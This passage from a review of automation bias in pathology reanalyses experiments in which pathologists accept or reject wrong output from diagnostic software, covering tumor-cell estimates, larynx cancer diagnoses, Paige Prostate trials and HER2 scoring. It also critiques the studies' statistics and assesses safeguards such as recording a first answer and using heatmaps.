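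Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference, and they write in their abstract only that time pressure "appeared to intensify" the severity. Casu is less careful in The Pathologist, writing of rushed pathologists, "They did not just make an error; they made a bigger one."

Rosbach and colleagues attribute the added error to hurried experts following the wrong advice more closely. Among the overturned estimates, they found an average reliance of 0.58 without the timer and 0.65 with it, where 1 means adopting the software's number completely. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09. It is also too small to account for the 8.4 extra points of error. Moving an extra 7% of the way from a first estimate to the advice would add that much only if the two were about 120 points apart, and percentages can differ by at most 100 points. A likelier cause is that the 19 overturned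 estimates made with the timer happened to include more patches on which the software was far off.

### How to measure the pull of a number

The weight of advice is how far a final estimate moved from the first estimate toward the advice. With $I$ for the initial estimate, $A$ for the advice and $F$ for the final estimate,

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

An expert who first says 20%, sees 45% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 25 points, a weight of 0.4. The formula breaks down when the first estimate equals the advice, since it then divides by zero. It also gives values below 0 for someone who moves away from the advice and above 1 for someone who overshoots it. Rosbach's team therefore used a variant that always stays between 0 and 1, which they call reliance:

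$$\text{reliance}=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

For the expert above, this also gives 0.4, but the variant ignores whether the expert moved toward or away from the software's suggestion. If the same expert had lowered the estimate to 10% after seeing 45%, the weight of advice would be −0.4, while reliance would be 0.22, as if the expert had partly followed the software.

An expert who never looks at the advice can still get a nonzero reliance score, because estimates vary from one reading to the next and the formula counts that variation as reliance. An expert who says 20% one week and 26% two weeks later, with an unread 45% on the screen, scores 0.24. The problem is worst where the software and the expert roughly agree. If the advice equals the expert's own long-run average for a patch, and the two readings vary randomly around that average in a normal distribution, measured reliance averages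 about 0.57.

Average reliance in the experiment was 0.51. It rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017; 95% interval for the rise, roughly 0.01 to 0.11). This is the best-supported effect of the timer, but hasty estimates probably also vary more, which would raise the score even if the experts used the advice as before.

### Nearly equal weights

A second analysis avoids some of these problems. It looks for the pair of weights that best predicts the final estimates from the first estimates and the advice:

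$$F=b_0+b_1 I+b_2 A$$

The full model also allows for experts whose estimates are generally high or low. Over all 560 assisted estimates, the weight was 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the advice. The table applies the published weights to an expert whose first estimate was 20%, ignoring the constant $b_0$. The last column shows the lowest advised percentage that would raise this expert's estimate over the 25% threshold.

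| | Weight of first estimate | Weight of advice | Final estimate if the advice is 45% | Advice needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 0.55 | 0.44 | 30.8% | 31.8% |
| Without the timer | 0.57 | 0.41 | 29.9% | 33.2% |
| With the timer | 0.50 | 0.48 | 31.6% | 31.3% |

If the patch really has 20% tumor cells, the expert's first estimate was correct, but the expert ends up approving a sample with too few tumor cells for the test. This happens with or without the timer, which moves the final estimate by less than two points. The timer would change this expert's decision only if the software's number fell between about 31 and 33%. An effect that small could easily exist without changing the number of negative consultations.

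The 0.07 difference between the timed and untimed weights may not be real. The team fitted the two sets of estimates separately and compared the weights by eye. They report standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04 for subsets of similar size, which would put the standard error of the difference at around 0.05.

### Is a weight of 0.44 a bias?

Rosbach and colleagues treat the weight of 0.44 as evidence of anchoring. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) retells the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman. People watched a rigged wheel of numbers stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so any influence it had on the guesses was a mistake.

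The software's estimate differs because it contains information. It was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate more than half the time, and someone with two roughly equally good estimates does best by averaging them. Collins makes this objection to a similar experiment, arguing that using informative advice isn't a bias just because the advice is sometimes wrong. Other doctors behave much the same way. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked general practitioners to estimate the cancer risk of invented patients before and after seeing a real risk calculator's output. On average, the doctors gave the calculator and their own judgment equal weight. Pálfi and colleagues took this as good news, because most earlier studies had found that people give advice much less weight than their own estimate.

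Rosbach's team also split the cases by whether the advice or the expert's first estimate was closer to the truth. The advice had a weight of 0.74 where it was closer and 0.30 where it was further away. The team concludes that the experts discounted poor advice but couldn't disregard it.

### What the weights would be if nobody looked at the advice

Weights like these can overstate the model's influence. An expert's second reading and the output of a reasonably good model both follow the true percentage, so the second reading will tend to be high where the model's number is high, even if the expert never saw that number. The first estimate doesn't fully account for this because it is an imperfect guide to the true percentage. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that regression weights are hard to interpret when the judge and the adviser have access to the same information.

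How large this effect could be is easy to work out for an invented case. Suppose the patches' true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points. The expert's two readings and the software each miss the truth by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the expert ignores the software. The regression would still give the advice a weight of

$$\frac{1/15^2}{1/25^2+1/15^2+1/15^2}\approx 0.42$$

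Real experts probably repeat some of their mistakes, for instance if they judge a patch by area instead of cell count both times. Repeated mistakes make the first estimate a better predictor of the second and leave less variation for the advice to explain. In the second row of the table, half the variance of the expert's error carries over to the second reading.

| Weight of the advice | All cases | Advice better than first estimate | Advice worse than first estimate |
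|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ignores it, errors all new | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Expert ignores it, half of the error repeats | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Rosbach's participants | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

An expert who ignored the software could thus produce most of the published pattern, including the large gap between better and worse advice. The gap comes from sorting the cases by whether the advice was better than the first estimate. When it was better, the first estimate was often badly off, so a fresh look tends to land closer to the truth and to the advice. If the truth is 40%, the first estimate 20% and the advice 45%, an unaided second reading of 40% has a weight of advice of 0.8. The difference between weights of 0.74 and 0.30 is therefore poor evidence that the experts could tell good advice from bad.

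The advice probably had some influence, but how much is quite uncertain. The 0.30 for worse advice has a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.37, which is above both invented rows, and every other experiment of this kind would lead us to expect some influence.

The timed weights have the same problem. Each expert was timed on the same ten patches in both rounds, so the first estimates for those patches were also rushed. In the invented case, making the expert's error 13% larger, as the timer did in the unaided round, raises the weight of the advice from 0.42 to 0.47 even though the expert gives the advice no more attention.

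Showing different experts the same patch with different software estimates would settle the question. The team did not do this because it would require planting errors, and they wanted to see how people respond to a real model's mistakes.

### When the software shares the expert's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, by Rosbach and colleagues, examines false confirmation. An expert who wrongly estimates 40% may take an incorrect software estimate of 45% as confirmation. The paper treats this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. The misled rate does not include these cases.

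In the first of two steps, they analyzed 216 cases in which the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate all erred in the same direction and the final estimate was off by more than five points. The closer the advice was to the first estimate, the closer the final estimate was to the advice, with a slope of 0.61. They took this as a sign of confirmation bias.

But an expert who gives all advice the same weight would produce the same pattern. If $w$ is that constant weight, then $F=(1-w)I+wA$, and subtracting $A$ from both sides gives

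$$F-A=-(1-w)(A-I)$$

So the final estimate is always closer to the advice when the advice is closer to the first estimate. The equation also implies that regressing $F-A$ on $A-I$ should give a negative slope. The paper describes this regression but reports a positive slope. Taken literally, that result would mean that an expert who began at 20% and saw 45% ended near 60%, well beyond the advice, which contradicts the rest of the data. The team probably subtracted one of the pairs in the opposite order. In that case, the slope is $1-w$, and 0.61 corresponds to a constant weight of 0.39.

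An expert who completely ignored the software would have a slope of 1 and, by this test, would show the most confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights, or ignoring the advice, could give the same result, so they added the second step.

However, they based their claim that time pressure weakens confirmation bias on the first step alone. The slope was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. Expressed as a constant weight, this is a rise from 0.35 to 0.44, which is the same small increase in reliance described earlier. With standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, the difference could also be due to chance.

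### Close advice and distant advice

The second step tests whether the experts gave more weight to advice that was close to their own wrong estimate. When the two were within 15 points of each other, the advice had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When they were farther apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. This comparison could in principle reveal false confirmation, because the advice would have the same weight in both groups if its closeness to the first estimate made no difference.

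The groups are small, though, with 78 and 139 cases, and the 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17. When the advice is always close to the first estimate, it is hard to tell from a regression which of the two the final estimate followed. The difference of 0.17 between the weights has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance alone could easily produce it.

The team also selected cases partly by their outcome. Both groups include only final estimates that were off by more than five points. In the close group only, the final estimate also had to err on the same side as the advice. If the truth was 30%, the first estimate 40% and the advice 45%, an expert who revised the estimate to 33% would be excluded, while one who revised it to 43% would be included. The filter therefore removes some of the experts who resisted the false confirmation, and it is stricter in the close group, where the team expected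 to find false confirmation.

Even if the weights are right, they don't show that experts dismissed distant advice. A weight of 0.60 on advice 10 points away moves the estimate by 6 points, and a weight of 0.43 on advice 30 points away moves it by about 13. Pálfi and colleagues explain that the weight can fall with distance either because people reject opinions too far from their own or because they move farther for distant advice, but not in full proportion to the distance. Among the general practitioners they studied, the calculator's influence did not fall substantially when its advice conflicted with the doctor's judgment.

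Two further comparisons suggest the same pattern as the weights, but no more conclusively. Average reliance was 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice, but the reliance formula tends to give higher values when the advice is close, even for someone who ignores it. The experts were also more confident when the advice was close (3.87 against 3.24 out of 5). Agreement may well have reassured them. But some patches look easier than they are, and an expert might feel sure about those from the start and also give an estimate close to the software's.

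False confirmation remains plausible, and it would be a serious problem with software trained on pathologists' labels, which may make the same mistakes they do. A better test would measure whether experts keep a wrong estimate more often after the software agrees with it than they do in a second unaided reading.

### Experience and confidence

To see who relied on the software most, Rosbach's team also grouped the experts by years of experience (under 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15) and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate.

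| Predictor | Change in reliance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in experience group | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| One point more confidence in the unaided estimate | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| One point more confidence in the assisted estimate | +0.08 | 0.02 |

The model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, which are three steps apart. The sample is small, with only two participants who had under five years of experience and three who had 10 to 15, so the result mostly compares eight people with 5 to 10 years of experience and 15 people with over 15 years. Experienced pathologists may also give steadier estimates, which would lower their reliance score whatever they thought of the software.

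The result for unaided confidence is borderline (p = 0.050), although it agrees with earlier research in which people who were surer of their own estimates took less advice. The link with confidence during the assisted reading is clearer, but the direction of cause is hard to tell because the experts rated their confidence after submitting the estimate. Someone who found the software's number convincing would move toward it and feel surer of the result, so higher confidence may be a consequence of relying on the advice rather than a reason for it. On average, confidence rose from 3.30 unaided to 3.64 with the software.

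### Less reliance and fewer errors

The reliance values in the table count movement toward both right and wrong advice, so they can't by themselves establish that experience protects pathologists from automation bias, as Rosbach and colleagues suggest it does. If the advice is 20 points from the first estimate, an expert whose reliance is lower by 0.18 moves 3.6 points less. The final estimate is then 3.6 points more accurate if the first estimate was right, and 3.6 points less accurate if the advice was right. The software was closer to the truth than the first estimate in more than half of the cases where the two differed in accuracy, so caution could have reduced these experts' accuracy about as much as it improved it. Rosbach and colleagues also warn that experienced pathologists may underuse good advice.

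Collins noticed this trade-off in an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. Every change to the procedure that made workers less likely to follow wrong recommendations also made them less likely to follow right ones, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists did far better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong and no worse when it was right, so resisting wrong suggestions doesn't have to mean doing worse with correct ones. The experienced radiologists may just have been better at reading mammograms unaided, though, and the same could be true of pathologists and their slides. The three papers on tumor-cell percentages don't break down the 38 negative consultations by experience or confidence, so they can't show whether the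 experts who relied less on the software were also misled less.

### A countdown and a day's caseload

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with 60 slides to read before evening can spend ten seconds on an easy one and ten minutes on one that looks odd. The countdown allowed ten seconds for every patch, so experts couldn't spend longer on the difficult ones. This could make them rely on the software more than they would on a busy day.

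Other differences work in the opposite direction. The timed half of each round lasted only a couple of minutes, too short to produce the fatigue that builds up over hours. The experts also gained nothing by finishing early, whereas a pathologist who accepts the software's number gets to the next case sooner. And an experiment with 20 patches can't reproduce the effect of seeing a few hundred numbers that seemed right, after which checking the next one may feel like a waste of time.

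Studies outside medicine conflict on whether time pressure makes people depend more or less on automated advice. Rastogi's team gave online workers between 10 and 25 seconds per decision, and those with more time disagreed more often with wrong recommendations. But Collins notes that the team reports only one statistical test of this pattern, and the result was barely significant.

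## 2023 to 2026: Cancers missed after wrong output from diagnostic software

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), Yaëlle Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues tested how pathologists judge whether a biopsy contains invasive cancer, a more basic task than estimating how much of a sample is tumor, as Rosbach's experts did. Eight pathologists diagnosed tissue from the larynx (voice box) with and without a model that overlooked some of the cancers.

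### Four diagnoses and a confidence score

A sheet of flat cells lines much of the larynx, and these cells can become abnormal long before they spread. The pathologists chose among four diagnoses of increasing severity. Non-dysplastic tissue has no precancerous changes. Low-grade dysplasia has mild changes and high-grade dysplasia has severe ones, but in both the abnormal cells are still confined to the sheet. In invasive carcinoma, they have grown into the tissue underneath. No special stain helps distinguish these diagnoses, and pathologists often disagree about them.

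The team trained the model on 1,949 slides from one Paris hospital. For each new slide, the model's last layer gives every diagnosis a risk $r$, which is lower for diagnoses that fit better. The software turns the four risks into probabilities and subtracts the second highest from the highest:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{-r_k}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j}}, \qquad \text{confidence}=p_{\text{highest}}-p_{\text{second}}$$

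The confidence score is the difference between the model's two highest probabilities. If the model gives high-grade dysplasia 48% and carcinoma 40%, the score is 8%. If it gives carcinoma 85% and high-grade dysplasia 10%, the score is 75%. The team labeled scores below 50% as low confidence. The score doesn't measure how likely the model is to be right. On two slides, the model classified high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma with high confidence.

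All eight readers reviewed the same 115 slides twice, at least two weeks apart, and were randomly assigned to start with or without the model. Three specialized in head and neck pathology, three were experienced in other areas, and two were early in their careers. With the model, they saw its diagnosis, the score as a percentage, a label of high or low confidence, and an optional heat map. Two experts outside the panel had set the reference diagnoses.

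The published rates for the four diagnoses imply that the model was right on 74 of the 115 slides, or 64%. The pathologists were also right in 64% of their unaided readings, and in 69% of their readings with the model. Wrong output was far more common than in Kiani's liver study, where the model erred about one time in six. But Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe only the carcinomas in detail.

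### Five cancers lost, at least 24 gained

Eight pathologists each read 39 slides containing carcinoma, giving 312 readings without the model and 312 with it. They recognized the carcinoma in 82.7% of readings unaided and 88.8% with the model, so misses fell from 54 to 35. The evidence for this improvement is moderate, because the published p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

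The model itself missed six of the 39 carcinomas, all with low confidence.

| | Model right (33 slides) | Model wrong (6 slides) | All 39 carcinomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted readings | 264 | 48 | 312 |
| Carcinomas missed | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Share missed | 6% | 40% | 11% |

(The paper's text gives 15 misses instead of 16 where the model was right, which leaves one of the 35 unaccounted for.)

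The term "induced errors", which Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues use for the 19 misses, is too strong for most of them. The pathologist appears to have found the carcinoma unaided in only five of the 19, spread over four slides. In the other 14, the same pathologist missed it both with and without the model, so the model can at most have confirmed an existing mistake. The slides were hard for people too. Several had been cut at an angle, one had crushed tissue, and one had carcinoma growing under a surface that looked normal.

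The five are negative consultations, and the published figures set rough limits on the misled rate. With the model, there were 29 right answers on the six slides. If all 29 had also been right unaided, the misled rate would be 5 out of 34, or 15%. It would be higher if some of the 29 had been wrong unaided, and could reach about 50% if the model's right output had prevented no misses overall. This wide range includes the 32% estimated for Kiani's pathologists and the 35% counted in Guo's lung trial.

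Wrong output was followed by five new misses, but total misses still fell by 19, so at least 24 other readings must have changed from missed to found. That is about five cancers newly found for each one newly missed, although some of the changes in both directions would have happened on any second reading.

Some misses are also worse than others, which a simple count doesn't show. A patient whose carcinoma is reported as high-grade dysplasia will still get close attention, while a report of normal tissue might end the investigation.

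The pathologists also missed cancers when they rejected correct output from the model. In 15 readings, they saw a correct output of carcinoma but chose high-grade dysplasia, and in 12 of these the model's confidence was high. By comparison, there were five overturned diagnoses, the kind of error that a hospital worried about automation bias would try to prevent by warning its staff against following the software.

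False alarms seem to have caused less harm, though the figures conflict. According to the paper's text, the model mistook three slides of high-grade dysplasia for carcinoma, and the pathologists corrected all three. But the model's published specificity (the share of cancer-free slides it did not call carcinoma) is 0.921, which implies six false alarms among the 76 cancer-free slides.

### Did less experienced pathologists ignore the score?

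The paper's most quoted finding is that less experienced pathologists followed wrong output without considering its low confidence score. On the six slides, one head and neck specialist accepted the model's output of high-grade dysplasia. Another rejected an output of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was closer to the correct diagnosis but still wrong. A recently qualified pathologist and a community pathologist who did not specialize in head and neck pathology followed outputs of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue.

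This is weak evidence about the effect of experience, because the severity of each mistake depended partly on what the model had proposed for that slide. The specialist who accepted high-grade dysplasia followed the software just as the newcomer did, but the software's suggestion for that slide was less wrong. Only the specialist who overruled the software clearly showed independent judgment, and he or she also missed the carcinoma.

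The experiment also can't show how the confidence score affected pathologists, because every assisted reading included it. Pathologists who followed a low-confidence output may have overlooked the score, or they may have seen it and still found the model's answer more convincing than their own. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show the same output with the score to some pathologists and without it to others.

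The averages also don't show whether pathologists followed the model when its confidence was low. On high-confidence slides, their agreement with the reference rose from 0.731 to 0.809 with the model, where 1 is perfect agreement. On low-confidence slides, it rose only from 0.522 to 0.533. Most of the pathologists may have sensibly discounted the model's output on those slides, or they may have followed it and the effects of its right and wrong answers canceled out.

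The 0.522 shows that the slides on which the model had low confidence were also hard for people. A pathologist who disregards the model on those slides is relying on judgment that is also unreliable. A low confidence score may therefore be a better reason to ask a colleague than to trust oneself.

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that a tutorial and a written guide were not enough, and suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence output. The alert would be hard to overlook, but it would not prevent errors made with high confidence, and pathologists might learn to click it away if it appeared on many slides. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, notes that few prospective studies in pathology have evaluated confidence thresholds or rules for passing doubtful cases on.

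### Paige Prostate and the option to defer

Commercial software has gone through larger tests. Raciti, Sue and colleagues tested Paige Prostate in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (2023). The software labels a prostate biopsy slide as suspicious or not and marks the most suspicious spot. Its maker, Paige, funded the study and took part in its design, analysis and writing. Most of the authors were Paige employees who owned shares in the company.

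Of the 18 pathologists mentioned in the abstract, 16 completed the study. Each read 610 slides, first unaided and then immediately afterward with the software's output, and could not change the first answer. They could call a slide cancerous or suspicious, call it benign, or defer by asking for something like another stain or a second opinion. Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct, reasoning that the extra work would most likely have led to the right diagnosis.

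By that measure, sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. The pathologists changed their answer in 797 of 9,760 pairs of readings. The table breaks these down, using counts from the paper, or subtraction where the paper gives only totals.

| Unaided answer | Answer with the software | Pairs of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74 |
| Wrong | Deferred | 267 |
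| Deferred | Right | 288 |
| Right | Deferred | 114 |
| Deferred | Wrong | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 |

The paper reports that 341 wrong readings became correct, but 267 of these were deferrals, meaning decisions to investigate further. A deferral is useful if the hospital does investigate, though it takes more resources than a right answer would.

The software was wrong on 27 slides. It missed five with cancer or suspicious findings and raised false alarms on 22 benign ones. Sixteen pathologists read each slide, giving 432 readings with wrong output. They changed 19 firm right answers to wrong ones, 12 of them after a false alarm. They also changed right answers to deferrals, in many cases after a false alarm. Raciti and colleagues attribute 112 of the changes to deferral to the software. On one benign slide that the software had flagged, six pathologists ended up deferring and one diagnosed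 cancer.

If only complete reversals count, the software misled pathologists at a rate of at least 12 out of 432, or about 3%. If all 112 of those deferrals also followed wrong output, as seems likely, the software led pathologists to reverse a correct answer or defer in at least 29% of readings where it was wrong. That is close to the estimate for Kiani's liver pathologists, who had only two diagnoses to choose from. Some pathologists who would otherwise have given a wrong diagnosis may have asked for more evidence because they could defer, although the study had no group without that option. Locking in the first answer may also have helped.

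Deferral offered less protection to pathologists who had been unsure from the start. In 35 readings, they first deferred and then gave a wrong answer, which matched the software's in 34 cases. These errors could matter more to a hospital than their small number suggests, because the software's output would have replaced a test that might have exposed the mistake.

None of the 16 pathologists dropped a firm diagnosis of cancer because the software had cleared the slide. Four readings changed from cancer to benign, but the software had flagged all four slides, and Raciti and colleagues suspect that the participants entered the wrong answer by mistake. However, the study gave little opportunity for such omission errors, because four of the five slides that the software missed had suspicious but inconclusive findings, and the fifth had 0.2 millimeters of cancer.

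One caption in the paper gives the losses attributable to the software as only 0.08%. That matches the 8 of 9,760 readings that became wrong *without* following the software's output. The main text reports 46 readings, or 0.47%, that became wrong and did follow it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its first authorization of an AI system in pathology on the study. The agency names false negatives and false positives as risks, and relies on the software's role as an aid to the pathologist to limit them. This safeguard works only to the extent that pathologists recognize wrong output. The FDA also notes that the study assessed single slides, not a patient's final diagnosis, which usually depends on several biopsies.

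### HER2 scores and the problem of perfect agreement

PathAI's AIM-HER2 software proposes a score for the protein HER2 in breast cancer. A stain makes the protein visible, and pathologists score the result as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The lower scores have become more important because some newer drugs also work in tumors with little HER2.

PathAI lists the test by Shamshoian and colleagues among its publications. The 20 pathologists scored cases with and without the software, three weeks apart, and five experts set the reference scores. With the software, the pathologists agreed more with one another, and their scores were also closer to the reference at the boundaries between 0 and 1+ and between 1+ and 2+.

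The abstract does not report how many wrong scores pathologists accepted. Such a count would also be difficult to interpret. An earlier version, *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, reports that fewer than 70% of pathologists agreed in a considerable share of cases. The software's measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts sat on the reference panel. A pathologist who accepts the software's score of 1+ might therefore be counted as misled by one panel but not by another.

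As with Marzahl's labels, greater agreement may only mean that people accepted what they were given. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (2026), pathologists' agreement on HER2 categories rose from 0.46 unaided to 1.00 with software, meaning they agreed with one another on every case. It is more likely that nobody overruled the software than that they all overruled it on exactly the same cases. Medical students reached only 0.78 with the same help, though their disagreements could have made their scoring better or worse.

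### Routine reporting at three English hospitals

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes Articulate Pro, a study of Paige Prostate in everyday work. Specialist pathologists at three hospitals used the software on 1,049 cases. Its maker, Paige, helped design the study and prepare the paper but did not analyze the data.

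At two of the hospitals, pathologists completed reports on 386 of the cases before seeing the software's output. When the report and the output differed in ways that could matter, the pathologist ordered a stain or asked a colleague, who could see both opinions. About 158 cases went through this step, and 21 reports changed. Five of these changes could have affected the patient's treatment or monitoring.

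The pathologists kept the original result in roughly 87% of the cases they reviewed. Of the 21 changes, 19 concerned the tumor's grade, and in ten of those the final grade matched neither the original grade nor the software's. In two cases, the software proposed a higher grade and the reviewing pathologist settled on a lower one. The software's disagreement seems mainly to have prompted the pathologists to look again.

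However, Articulate Pro could not detect when pathologists accepted wrong output. Browning and colleagues judged the software against the final report, which the pathologist had written after seeing the software's output. If a pathologist accepted a false alarm, the final report recorded cancer and the software was counted as correct. The paper therefore lists only the errors that pathologists rejected. Among the 386 cases, it lists 22 false alarms and 11 cases in which the software missed cancer or suspicious findings, including two definite cancers.

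This may explain a change between two phases of the study. When pathologists at the two hospitals reported before seeing the output, the software raised false alarms in 22 of 65 benign cases (34%). When they could see the output from the start, it did so in 13 of 101 (13%). Browning and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The cases were different, and the first phase involved more checking, so the software may really have made fewer errors on the later ones. But the recorded rate would also have fallen if pathologists had begun to accept some of the false alarms. The overall proportions of benign and cancerous diagnoses did not change significantly from the period before the software arrived. This makes widespread acceptance less likely, but a few cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

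Pathologists also ordered fewer special stains once they had the software. At the busiest of the three hospitals in the study, they ordered them in 24% of cases, down from 39%. This will often have avoided an unnecessary test. But a stain is also an independent check on the software, and the study does not show which of the omitted stains would have contradicted it.

The pathologists valued the software most for supporting a benign diagnosis. By the end, all eight survey respondents agreed that slides it had cleared would generally be benign or, at most, show early changes short of cancer. In the phase with the locked reports, 11 of the 54 cases it cleared (20%) had cancer or suspicious findings in the final report. Nine of the 11 were inconclusive findings, which the software's makers had not trained it to recognize as a separate category. Still, confidence in a clean result could lead a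 pathologist to skim the rest of the slide, and Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists keep examining all the tissue.

One case suggests that even a reading made before the software's output may not be fully independent of it. A pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious spot, leaned toward benign and considered ordering a stain, but submitted the initial report without one because the software's result was coming next. The software flagged the spot, and a stain confirmed cancer. The records show a cancer found with the software's help, although the pathologist might well have found it alone if no software had been available. Raciti's participants also knew help was coming, so some of their unaided answers may have been less careful than usual.

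### Newer models and language-model assistants

Guo's lung trial remains the clearest test of a newer slide-level model, because it counted correct answers that pathologists abandoned after seeing wrong output. Much other recent work does not test how people use the software. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared prostate software with the consensus of 11 unaided pathologists, but included no readings by pathologists using the software. It describes automation bias as an important risk that researchers have not yet fully characterized.

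Assistants built on language models could pose a different problem from software that only draws a box around a cell, because they can produce a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis. That justification may cite features that sound right but aren't on the slide. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Researchers also appear not to have published any experiment in which pathologists read the same slides with and without a language-model assistant to measure how many correct diagnoses its errors overturned.

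## Reading order, explanations and forced reflection as safeguards

Most proposals against automation bias leave the software as it is and change how people receive its suggestions. A pathologist might have to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's, get an explanation along with it, stop to think before accepting it, or practice on cases where it is wrong. No published experiment appears to have given one of these safeguards to some pathologists but not others and then shown both groups wrong advice. Nearly all the evidence comes from other doctors, veterinarians and lay people. (The majority vote that Gu and colleagues tested on pathologists combines their answers afterward and doesn't protect the individual reader.)

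### Committing to an answer first

Answering first is meant to prevent anchoring, because people who have already written down their own answer need a reason to change it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who all read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the software's output at once. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The software's errors arose naturally, and the majority view of at least ten other radiologists served as the reference.

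The table shows accuracy on the findings where the team expected radiologists to disagree least, which makes the reference most reliable.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Output shown after a first answer | 94% | 66% |

The readers who committed to an answer before seeing the software's suggestion did slightly better than the others when the software was wrong, by 4 points, and slightly worse when it was right. The 4-point advantage could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4.5 points. Across all findings, their accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the others.

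These readers seem to have largely ignored the software. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own in about 95% of the cases where the software disagreed. They were probably too stubborn. A finding is either present or absent, so when a reader and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right. The software was right on 94% of findings and the readers on 90%, and the readers' final answers differed from the software's on 11%, so the software must have been right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

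Part of the reason may be that reopening 33 finished answers is tedious. In Raciti's prostate study, pathologists also committed to a first answer but had only one question per slide, and they changed about 8% of their answers. The veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer first found the software useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who did not, though both groups took about the same time.

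A much larger experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), was inconclusive about the effect of reading order. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors each judged 12 photographs of skin. In half the conditions, participants answered alone and then with the software. In the others, they answered with the software and then reconsidered with its output hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either the lay people or the doctors.

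Xu and colleagues still recommend that doctors answer first, because more participants were "deferential" when the software came first. They counted people as deferential if they got none of the images right on which the software was wrong. But each person saw only two or three such images, and doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so a doctor who never looked at the advice would miss all of these images about three times in four. The largest increase in deference among doctors was 19 percentage points, for those who saw explanations written by a language model. With about 19 doctors per condition, that is three or four people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch the software's errors depends on thinking for themselves first. This is plausible, but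 the deference measure supports it only weakly.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw the opinion before or after forming their own. The closest evidence for pathologists comes from Browning and colleagues' study of routine prostate reporting. The phases with late and early AI output covered different cases, so comparing them can't show which order prevents more errors.

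### What a first answer makes measurable

Whether or not recording a first answer protects against automation bias, it lets researchers count overturned judgments, as Rosbach and colleagues did with their 38 estimates.

Fogliato's records allow a similar check. Readers who gave an answer before seeing the software's output changed it toward the software's answer 65 times, and they saw wrong output on roughly 630 findings. Even if all 65 changes had been from a right answer to a wrong one, they would account for errors on only about a tenth of those findings. Without the first answers, the software's wrong output could appear to have caused the 34% error rate in the table.

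To count overturned diagnoses in routine work, a laboratory would also need to store the algorithm's output as the pathologist saw it, and would need a reference that neither the pathologist nor the algorithm had influenced, such as a special stain or a blind second reading. It could limit the extra work by asking pathologists for a first answer on only a random sample of cases.

### Explanations

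Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* that the best image-analysis models are often opaque even to their developers. Explanations, most commonly heatmaps, are supposed to help people check a model's output by showing what it is based on. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a 2026 review, suggests that a pathologist could become suspicious if the heatmap highlights a tissue fold or debris instead of tumor cells.

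This works only if the software based its suggestion on the wrong part of the image. If it misclassifies a dying cell as a mitotic figure, the heatmap may well highlight that cell, just as it would a real mitotic figure, and the pathologist still has to decide what the cell is. In the tests described in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), some heatmaps also confused pathologists because they were scattered across the image or concentrated on the wrong spot.

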